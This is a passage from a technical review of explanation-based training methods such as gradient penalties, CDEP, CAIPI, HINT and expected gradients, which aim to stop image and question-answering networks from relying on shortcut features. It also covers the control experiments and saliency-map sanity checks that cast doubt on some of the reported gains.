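CDEP was therefore the only one of the three to shift the network towards shape, though only partly. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would have removed the shortcut completely. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut does have its own pixels, CDEP had no advantage over the gradient penalty. It reached 97.2%, compared with 99.0% for the gradient penalty and 60.1% for ordinary training.

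The target can also be nonzero. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly recommended jail for 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network barely changed these figures (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to give race and its interactions more importance instead of penalising them. The rates fell to 39% and 20%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 67.8% to 68.8%.

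### Coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs

CDEP's best-known test used a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions for training diagnostic models. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of them, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, have a colourful patch next to them. A network can therefore label many lesions benign from the patch alone.

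The researchers made the masks with a program that divided each photograph into segments of similar colour and picked out those that differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin tone. They then trained only the last layers of a network that others had pre-trained on everyday photographs. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Test images without patches | All test images |
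|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary training, patched images deleted | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty, restricted settings | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best on the unpatched test images, but deleting the patched training images gave half as much improvement over ordinary training. CDEP's lead over deletion was 0.01, not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was up to 0.006. Deletion is also much simpler, although it discards about 45% of the data.

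The gradient penalty's poor result is hard to interpret. Memory limits forced the researchers to use batches of only 16 images, and training failed numerically at higher learning rates, so they could not search widely for good settings. They conclude that penalising gradients does not help with complex features such as patches and makes the relevant ones harder to learn, but poor settings could also explain the result.

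The test set also lacks the most informative cases, which are malignant lesions with a patch beside them. The danger is that a model will call such a lesion benign because of the patch, but no malignant lesion in the dataset has one. A higher AUC on the full test set also does not prove that a network uses the patches. The network trained without any patched images improved just as much when the patched test images were included, from 0.88 to 0.93.

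Singh and colleagues later reported different figures for the same comparison. On images without patches, the AUC was 0.93 for ordinary training, 0.76 for the gradient penalty and 0.95 for CDEP. The order is unchanged, but ordinary training and CDEP both scored 0.06 higher than before, three times the gap between them. The later comparison omits the network trained after deleting the patched images.

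CDEP removed only the shortcut that the masks covered. The penalised and unpenalised networks both learned to use rulers, which doctors often place beside lesions they believe to be cancerous. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found some sort of measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

### Corrections from a user

The gradient penalty needs a mask before training starts and a model that has gradients. Teso and Kersting (2018) removed both requirements in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* with a procedure called CAIPI. It extends active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects an unlabelled example, usually one whose label it predicts with low confidence, for a person to label. CAIPI also shows that person the model's prediction and a LIME explanation of it.

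If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the user has nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts of the example, the user marks them. For each marked part, CAIPI adds a fixed number of *counterexamples* to the training data. These are copies of the example with the same label, but with the marked part randomised or replaced. CAIPI then retrains the model and repeats the cycle until the model is good enough or the user's time runs out.

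Counterexamples work on any model that can learn from data, including one without gradients. Zaidan and colleagues deleted relevant phrases and required the classifier to become less confident, whereas CAIPI changes irrelevant parts and requires the answer to stay the same. Teso and Kersting allow the replacement to come from another example of the same class, but this would not help with the grey squares of Decoy MNIST, which have the same brightness throughout a class.

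In a linear model, counterexamples have almost the same effect as a gradient penalty. Consider again the model with inputs $x_1=y+\text{noise}$ and $x_2=y$, whose test error was 2.0 after ordinary training. Suppose each training example gains one copy in which $x_2$ is a random number with the same variance. Training then minimises

$$\big[(1-w_1-w_2)^2+0.25\,w_1^2\big]+\big[(1-w_1)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+w_2^2\big].$$

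The copies contribute the term $w_2^2$, which equals the gradient penalty on the spurious feature. The solution is $w_1=0.75$ and $w_2=0.125$, with a test error of 0.22. Five copies per example lower the error to 0.20, close to the best possible, so most of the benefit comes from the first copy.

Teso and Kersting found a similar pattern on a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. A network without corrections scored 48% on the test set. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. The researchers already knew where every decoy was and corrected every training image, so this experiment did not use the interactive loop.

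They did run the loop with simulated users who never made mistakes. On the Toy Color images, where a corner rule and a top-row rule both fit the data, the corrections moved one type of linear classifier towards whichever rule the simulated user preferred. They had little effect on another type, which could not learn a rule involving only a few pixels because it tends to spread its weights over many features. Explanation feedback can select only among rules that the model is suited to learning.

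The loop also depends on people noticing bad explanations. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a scripted sequence of a system learning to classify tiny images. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations pointed to the right pixels and fell to 12% when they did not, although the predictions were identical. The researchers had written the explanations themselves, so the study shows that people respond to explanations, but not that a real model's explanations are reliable.

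Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied this approach, which they call explanatory interactive learning, to a problem in plant science. They used 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, 504 healthy and 1,906 from plants infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. The team recorded hyperspectral images, which measure light at many wavelengths, and extracted ordinary colour images from them.

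A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. This seemed suspiciously high, since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM heat maps showed that the network relied on the leaf when it classified a disc as healthy, but on the agar when it classified one as infected, even if spots were visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar under healthy and infected leaves reflected light differently, and this difference was also present in the test images.

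A biologist on the team decided that the background was always a wrong reason, which gave a mask for every image. The researchers then retrained the network, penalising gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of single pixels. Grad-CAM builds its heat maps from that layer.

Balanced accuracy on the original test images fell from 99% to 95%, and the heat maps now highlighted the leaf and often the disease spots themselves. But the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty by inspecting these heat maps, so the maps are not independent evidence that it worked. A better test replaced the background of every test image with a uniform value. With the average background value from the training images, the ordinarily trained network scored 81% and the penalised network 87%. With the average value of whole images, the scores were 50% and 82%. The size of the improvement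 therefore depends heavily on a fairly arbitrary choice of replacement value.

The correction failed on the ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but could not stop the network from using the background in every run. They attribute this to the limited information about the leaf in colour images, because most of the wavelengths that helped the hyperspectral network lie outside a colour camera's range. If the core feature is hard to detect, a network penalised for using the shortcut has little else to use.

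### Rewarding the right region

Marking some inputs as irrelevant does not specify which ones the model should use. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward relevant inputs because nobody knows how large their gradients should be. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which avoids this problem by constraining only how inputs rank in importance.

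They applied it to visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. Such models often rely on patterns in the language. Asked what colour some bananas are, a model may answer "yellow" without using the picture. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by making answer frequencies differ between the training and test sets. The most common answer to "What sport...?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing.

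The human feedback came from an earlier project in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question about it. These records covered 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the data. The network divides an image into candidate regions, each usually containing an object. HINT scores each region by $E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average human attention inside and outside the region.

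The network's own importance score for region $r$, written $\alpha_r$, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that encode the region, added up over those numbers. HINT then fine-tunes the network to minimise

$$\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\left|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\right|+\lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error. If people rank a skateboard above a boy, but their importance scores in the network are 0.2 and 0.7, the pair adds 0.5 to the loss. Once the order is right, it adds nothing. As with the gradient penalty, training requires second derivatives.

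Accuracy rose from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP and from 62.85% to 63.38% on the standard version of the dataset. Training with a quarter of the human records, covering 1.5% of the data, still raised accuracy on VQA-CP by about 5 points.

The network also has an attention mechanism, which assigns each region a weight before the network computes the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues trained these weights to match human attention, using the same ranking loss, but accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at 39.37%. The later layers can ignore a region even if its weight is high. To measure faithfulness, the researchers hid regions one at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights. Training an explanation that is barely connected to the prediction can improve the explanation without changing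 the prediction.

Other results make it less certain that HINT worked by directing the network to the right regions. Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.21% to 67.27%. Accuracy fell slightly on questions about numbers and rose by only 3 points on other questions. On new images, the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and human attention rose from −0.09 to only 0.18. Other researchers later got similar gains using random regions.

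### Beyond the gradient at a single input

A model can satisfy a gradient penalty while still using the penalised feature, because the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. For example, $\min(x,1)$ has a gradient of zero at $x=2$, although setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation.

*Integrated gradients*, an earlier explanation method, avoids the problem by comparing the input with a reference input. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies this average by the difference between them. In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. The attributions always add up to this change, a property called completeness.

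Integrated gradients has two drawbacks for training. The user must choose a reference, and with an all-black image as the reference, for example, black pixels can never count as important. It also takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations to explain one prediction. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, solved both problems with *expected gradients*, which averages over references drawn from the training data:

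$$\phi_i(x)=\mathop{\mathbb E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a random training example and $\alpha$ is a random position on the line between it and $x$. One draw of $x'$ and $\alpha$ per example at each training step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps, so the method adds only one gradient computation per step.

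Erion and colleagues also replaced the mask with general preferences about how attributions should relate to each other, so nobody has to mark individual examples. For images, they penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, this more than doubled accuracy on test images with heavy random noise, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not give this robustness. They first had to rescale each image's attributions, because a network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all its attributions without changing any prediction.

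They used the activity of leukaemia patients' genes to predict how the patients' cells would respond to drugs. Penalising differences between the attributions of genes known to interact significantly improved predictions for new patients. The improvement disappeared when they replaced the map of gene interactions with a random one of the same size. This is good evidence that the biological knowledge was responsible, and not just the extra penalty. Plain gradients with the correct map gave no significant improvement.

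A third preference, for concentrating importance in a few features, improved predictions of ten-year survival when the model was trained on only 100 patients. These experiments show that expected gradients can be a better basis for a penalty than plain gradients. They do not show that penalising expected gradients removes reliance on spurious features, because none of them involved a known shortcut. Rieger and colleagues did test this, and found that the penalty worked on Decoy MNIST (97.8%) but not on ColorMNIST.

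The two groups disagree about the speed of expected gradients. Rieger and colleagues left the method out of their skin-lesion experiment because they found that it was too slow and used too much memory. Erion and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in how Rieger's team implemented the method, and report that it often trains faster than CDEP.

In 2021 Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, raised a different objection to input gradients, which treat the trained model as fixed and ignore how the training data shaped it. They turned to influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a model's parameters $\theta$ would change if a training example changed slightly. For an example with input $x$ and loss $L$, the estimate is

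$$H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. Inverting this matrix for a neural network is very expensive, so Shao and colleagues replaced the inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$. The inner gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ determines how the example would update the parameters, so the whole expression measures how much each input value affects that update. They added this up over the parameters, multiplied it by the input gradient, and penalised the square of the product inside the mask. The simplification keeps the cost low but gives up the part of the formula that estimates the effect of retraining.

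On Decoy MNIST, the new penalty corrected the network in fewer passes through the data than the gradient penalty, but the whole run took 9 minutes rather than 7. The researchers also tested larger networks on photographs of horses and dogs, where many horse pictures carry a text tag naming their source, and on colour images of the sugar beet leaves. They randomised either the part of each image that should not matter or everything else. A network that is right for the right reasons should still score well when the irrelevant part is randomised, and should score close to the 50% expected from guessing when everything else is.

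| Dataset and randomised part | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs: source tag | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs: everything else | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves: background | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves: leaf tissue | 70% | 54% | 51% |

On the leaves, the influence penalty almost eliminated the use of the background, but 62% is still a weak result for a task with two classes. The results on the horse pictures are more puzzling, because the influence penalty gave the highest accuracy without the tag, but the network also scored 76% when little besides the tag was intact, more than after ordinary training. Shao and colleagues take the difference between 84% and 76% as a sign of success, but by their own criterion the 76% should have been lower than after ordinary training, as it was with the gradient penalty.

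### How the methods differ

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six of these methods and classifies them by the explanation they use and by whether the feedback acts as a penalty, a reward or new training data. The table adds expected gradients to this classification and lists the computation and feedback each method needs.

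| Method | Explanation | How feedback acts | Main added cost | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Input gradient | Penalty | Second derivatives through the whole network | Mask of irrelevant inputs |
| Gradient penalty on the last convolutional layer | Grad-CAM | Penalty | Second derivatives through the later layers | Mask of irrelevant regions |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Penalty | Extra forward computation; no second derivatives | Target score for each chosen group of inputs |
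| CAIPI | LIME or another method | New training data | Slow explanations and a larger training set | Corrections to the explanations shown |
| HINT | Gradient for each image region | Reward | Second derivatives | Human ranking of regions for some examples |
| Expected gradients | Gradients averaged between pairs of examples | Penalty | One more gradient per step; second derivatives | General preference, such as smoothness, or a mask |
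| Influence penalty | Simplified influence function times input gradient | Penalty | Derivatives with respect to both inputs and parameters | Mask of irrelevant inputs |

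## Controls that questioned the gains, 2019 to 2024

Most early experiments compared a model trained with an explanation penalty to one trained without it. When the penalised model did better under distribution shift, researchers usually concluded that it had begun to use the right evidence. But a penalty can also have effects that don't depend on the human markings, such as making the model less confident or less sensitive to all its inputs. A control experiment can separate these effects by keeping the penalty but replacing the markings with meaningless ones.

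### Random regions in visual question answering

The best-known control experiment tested HINT, which fine-tunes a question-answering network to rank image regions by importance in the same order as people do. It also tested a related method by Wu and Mooney, self-critical reasoning (SCR), which only requires identifying the influential regions. SCR penalises the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to an uninfluential region than to an influential one. It also penalises the network if a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct one to the most important region. The published accuracies on VQA-CPv2, whose training and test sets have different answer frequencies, were 46.7% for HINT and 49.5% for SCR.

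Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reran both methods with human markings and three useless substitutes. The first inverted the human scores, so the network learned to rely on regions people considered irrelevant. The second gave every region a random score between 0 and 1. The third drew new random scores on each pass through the data, so the regions marked as important kept changing. The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CPv2 over five runs.

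| Regions marked as important | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline network) | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% |
| Human-marked | 48.2% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn on each pass | 48.1% | 71.9% | 49.2% | 69.6% |

The useless markings raised test accuracy as much as the human ones, to within 0.2 percentage points. Statistical tests showed no significant difference between the versions of either method, although every version differed from the baseline. HINT with human markings and HINT with useless ones were also both right or both wrong on 90–92% of the test questions, compared with 84% for HINT and the baseline.

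The human markings had a small effect on which regions the network used. The rank correlation between the network's importance scores and human attention was 0.10 after training on human markings, about 0.05 after random ones, and 0.01 for the baseline. But even with human markings, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones.

### Why meaningless markings can help

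Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning any measure that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the VQA-CPv2 training set and a less common one in the test set, so anything that makes the network answer "no" less often will raise its test score. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human markings, and to about 67% with irrelevant or random ones. On all other questions, every version of both methods stayed within about two points of the baseline. On the standard VQAv2 dataset, where answer frequencies do not change, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

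To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the penalty with one that uses no image regions at all. With $p$ for the network's scores for all possible answers, $a$ for the correct scores and BCE for binary cross-entropy, they minimised

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p,0).$$

The second term pushes every score towards zero, including that of the correct answer. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training examples gave 48.9%, and applying it to all of them gave 48.2%. The formula alone doesn't explain the gain, because a network that minimised this loss exactly would output $a/(1+\lambda)$, which leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged. The benefit must come from how brief fine-tuning disturbs a network that has already learned the answer frequencies.

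For HINT, the effect of random markings can be worked out from its loss, which adds $|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|$ for every pair of regions whose importance scores $\alpha$ are in the wrong order. If the target order is random and changes on each pass, every pair is wrong half of the time. The average penalty is then

$$\tfrac12\sum_{r<r'}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r| ,$$

which is zero only if all regions are equally important. One way to get there is to shrink all the gradients. Quintin, who reviewed this research in a roundup of papers for the AI alignment community, makes a similar guess, that random markings work by limiting the overall size of the input gradients and so make the model's behaviour smoother.

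Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a network using the right regions would improve on both the training and the test data, so the drop in training accuracy is evidence against these methods. This argument is weaker, because a model that gives up a shortcut should do somewhat worse on data where the shortcut works. In the earlier linear example with one core and one spurious feature, the error under training conditions rose as the test error fell.

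The control covers two methods on a task whose main shortcut is in the language, so marking image regions discourages that shortcut only indirectly. A mask placed directly over a shortcut might well be more useful than a random one. Erion and colleagues had run a comparable control on their leukaemia data, where a random map of gene interactions removed the improvement.

### Better maps without better predictions

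A saliency map is an attribution displayed as an image. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) examined whether networks that cope better with distribution shift also have saliency maps that agree better with expert markings. They had assumed so when they began the project.

They tested the gradient penalty and four other ways of using a mask that marks the relevant region:

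- GradMask is a variant of the gradient penalty that acts on the difference between the two class scores.
- ActDiff compares the network's internal representation of each image with its representation of a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, and penalises the difference.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these two representations apart, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.
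- The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies and tests on intact images.

The first dataset was synthetic. Each image contained one or two crosses, which determined the label, and a small box in one of the bottom corners. The box's position matched the label in training and indicated the opposite label in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way learned only the box and scored an AUC of 0. All five methods stopped the network from relying on the box, although the two gradient-based ones trained unstably and never reached the best possible score. On this dataset, networks with better saliency maps also made better predictions.

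The other two datasets contained real chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one collection and 90% of the sick patients from the other, and the test set reversed this. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differed. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The masks for this task were boxes experts had drawn around the signs of disease.

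The researchers selected the highest-scoring pixels in each saliency map, as many as the mask contained. The map's score is the area these pixels share with the mask divided by the total area covered by both, so 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives average scores over ten runs for maps made with integrated gradients.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: map overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: map overlap |
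|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Several methods improved prediction, but better prediction did not consistently come with greater map overlap. On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap, while GradMask had one of the highest overlaps and predicted no better than chance. On the heart images, training on shuffled copies gave the best predictions but much less overlap than ActDiff. Viviano and colleagues found no clear relationship between overlap and prediction across individual runs on either X-ray dataset, whether they made the maps using integrated gradients, using plain gradients or by covering parts of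 the image.

They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A circular mask cannot separate the heart from differences in exposure or contrast that affect the whole image. A network can also learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to the same pattern outside it. The pneumonia results are harder to interpret because the overlap was low for every method, which makes differences between the methods hard to detect.

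The gradient penalty's poor results are weak evidence against the method. An automatic search over strengths from 0.0001 to 10 chose 0.0001, the weakest, for both X-ray tasks that had a shortcut, so the penalty was barely applied. The penalty's lower AUC on the heart images may be due to other settings, such as a learning rate less than a tenth of the one used for ordinary training.

This search was helped by a validation set in which the shortcut was reversed, as in the test set. Viviano and colleagues also ran a version in which the validation set contained the same shortcut as the training set and every penalty had a strength of 1. On pneumonia, the ordinary network, GradMask and the gradient penalty all reached a validation AUC of 0.92 but a test AUC of only 0.36 or 0.37. They therefore recommend taking the validation data from a different environment, even if nobody knows exactly how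 it differs. They did not try random masks, so regularisation may account for part of the gains in their main experiment too.

### Whether a saliency map reflects the model

Maps and predictions could also fail to match because the maps are not faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network has learned. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Maps that are the same for both networks cannot explain how the images relate to their labels.

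Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes an input gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model at all. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

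These tests matter for explanation penalties because a penalty can change a network only if the explanation depends on the network's weights. Many of the penalties use plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which do depend on the weights. Two later studies showed that both passes and failures on these tests are hard to interpret.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the result depends on the task. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it for good reason. They therefore made images that contained a digit and sometimes a shape, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. Guided backpropagation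 and plain gradients both pass this test, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the check is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that an uninformative map can score very well on the weight-randomisation test. A common measure of map similarity depends on covariance, which is zero for random noise. Noise therefore appears to change completely when the weights do, and plain gradients are noisy in many networks. The test also randomises the upper layers first, leaving the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no higher layer can, so a faithful map should not highlight the grass before or after the upper layers change. When Binder and colleagues measured faithfulness by blurring parts of the image and recording the effect on the prediction, guided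 backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking on the weight-randomisation test.

Quintin proposes a test closer to how penalties use explanations. The experimenter marks every feature that could support the right answer, then raises the penalty until the explanation gives those features almost no importance. If the model is still accurate, it must still be using them, so any remaining accuracy measures how far training can change the explanation without stopping the model from using those features.

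### Supervision that needs the right regions

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism of earlier methods but showed that human markings can improve visual question answering in a way random ones cannot. Their method, visual feature importance supervision, adds four objectives to the usual prediction error. They tested it on three datasets, including CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact masks for every question. For each, they made a test set whose answer frequencies differed from those in the training set.

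On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised accuracy under this shift from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random regions in all four objectives, accuracy fell to 33.3%. On the two datasets of real photographs, VisFIS gained two to three points over ordinary training, while using random regions lowered accuracy by one to two points. On CLEVR-XAI, HINT scored 38.0% and SCR 37.3%. Neither was better than a baseline that hides random regions during training and uses no human markings, which scored 39.1%.

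The researchers also replaced the human markings in one of the four objectives at a time. The last column gives the resulting accuracy under shift on CLEVR-XAI. With human markings in all four objectives, accuracy was 43.8%.

| Objective | What the network learns to do | Accuracy with random regions in this objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Answer correctly from the important regions alone | 36.7% |
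| Uncertainty | Give all answers similar probabilities when it has only unimportant regions | 41.9% |
| Alignment | Score the importance of regions as people do | 39.6% |
| Invariance | Give unimportant regions importance scores of zero | 44.2% |

Of the four objectives, invariance is the closest to the 2017 gradient penalty, and it worked as well with random regions as with regions marked by humans. The benefit of the human markings therefore came from the other three objectives, especially sufficiency, which trains the network on altered inputs and does not use an explanation. Ying and colleagues rescaled every explanation to the same length before penalising it, so smaller gradients cannot account for the result with random regions.

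Ying and colleagues also measured plausibility, the agreement between a network's explanations and human markings. Across their networks, average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14). VisFIS produced less plausible explanations than ordinary training, despite its higher accuracy. The researchers then grouped 4 million individual predictions by how faithful their explanations were. They counted an explanation as faithful if the network's confidence stayed high when it received only the highest-scoring regions, or fell when those regions were removed. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility made essentially no difference.

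This may explain why making explanations look right so often fails to help, but the pattern is only a correlation. Easy questions, for instance, might lead to both correct answers and plausible explanations.

The third finding casts doubt on a common way of evaluating these methods. Researchers often score a model on whether it is right for the right reasons, for example by its accuracy when it receives only the important regions, or by how rarely its answer changes when unimportant regions do. VisFIS improved such scores considerably. But across about 100 networks on CLEVR-XAI, three of these scores correlated only weakly with accuracy under shift (0.33, 0.16 and 0.02), while ordinary test accuracy correlated at 0.86. Combining the three scores with test accuracy did not improve the correlation (0.85). In three other combinations of network and dataset, adding the scores lowered the correlation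 twice and raised it once, from 0.859 to 0.875.

Ying and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend these scores as measures of how well a model will generalise. However, the problem may be the test. If a network can do well under a change in answer frequencies without using the right regions, a score that measures use of those regions will be a poor predictor of how well it does on the test.

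### Correct answers without the relevant region

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found that the tests do have this problem. An answer is visually grounded if the network infers it from the parts of the image that matter to the question. Reich and Schultz argue that a test free of shortcuts should require both grounding and correct reasoning, so hardly any correct answers should be badly grounded.

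They examined four tests with shifted answer frequencies, two of which Ying and colleagues had introduced, and classified each answer as well or badly grounded. Between 64% and 78% of the correct answers were badly grounded, depending on the test and the network. Higher accuracy on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a network has started to use the right regions, and a network that does start to use them will not necessarily score higher. This makes the results of Shrestha and colleagues less surprising, since VQA-CPv2 was one of the four tests.

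Reich and Schultz then built a test that changes the relevant part of the image. They selected questions from an existing dataset where the answer is the name of an object, such as "cat". They replaced that object with up to ten others from the same category, such as a dog or a bird, and left the question unchanged. A network that uses the object to answer should change its answer to match. The replacement was easy because the networks received each image as a list of objects with names, attributes and positions. Replacing objects in photographs would require realistic image editing.

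Four trained networks of different designs scored 40–43% on the original questions but 14–21% on the altered ones. At most 6% of the altered questions received a correct but badly grounded answer. A fifth system, which applies fixed rules to the list of objects, scored 39% on the original questions and 81% on the altered ones.

The researchers then retrained the four networks on corrected lists, in which the object relevant to the question was always present and accurately described. Accuracy on the altered questions rose to between 59% and 64%, while accuracy on the originals rose by less than two points. Testing only on the original questions would have missed almost all of this improvement. The improvement required no explanation penalty, which suggests that the networks had ignored the relevant objects partly because the training data described them unreliably.

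### Controls for a convincing experiment

Random masks show how much of a gain depends on what the annotator marked. The linear example illustrates why they are needed. Suppose each of the two features has an even chance of being masked in any training example. The penalty then falls equally on both weights, at half strength. With a total strength of 1, training minimises

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+0.5\,(w_1^2+w_2^2),$$

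which gives $w_1=0.31$ for the core feature and $w_2=0.46$ for the spurious one. The test error is 0.72, compared with 2.0 without a penalty and 0.25 with the correct mask. Random masks thus achieve nearly three quarters of the improvement, although the model still relies mainly on the spurious feature. Without this control, an experimenter would credit the whole improvement to the annotation.

Random masks should cover as much of the input as the real ones, and the experimenter should tune the penalty strength separately for random and real masks. Friedrich and colleagues also tried arbitrary masks when they compared six methods.

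Comparing human masks with random ones can overstate the benefit of human annotation, because wrong masks make some methods perform worse. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS scored 10.5 points higher with human masks than with random ones, but only 4.7 points higher than the best method that used no masks. The 4.7-point gain is the fairer estimate of how much the annotation helped.

A uniform gradient penalty is a suitable control for methods that penalise gradients, because it uses no information about which features are spurious. Penalising with the correct mask clearly beats it in the linear example, but on Teney and colleagues' activity photographs the uniform penalty did almost exactly as well as their penalty on aligned gradients.

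A method that beats both comparisons may still have improved for some other reason, so a convincing experiment also needs to test whether the prediction changes when only the spurious feature of a test example is altered. Decoy MNIST comes close to this, whereas VQA-CPv2 only changes how often each answer occurs. Reich and Schultz's test is the counterpart for the core feature, where the prediction should change.

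The choice of replacement can affect the result, as it did for Schramowski and colleagues' leaf images, so trying several is safer. For the skin-lesion photographs, the experimenter could add a coloured patch beside malignant lesions and count how many diagnoses switch to benign.

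## Explanation penalties for text classifiers, 2019 to 2026

A text classifier receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, so a network has no gradient with respect to the word itself. But its first step replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training, and researchers take gradients with respect to those numbers. A common attribution for token $i$ is *input times gradient*,

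$$a_i=\sum_j e_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ij}},$$

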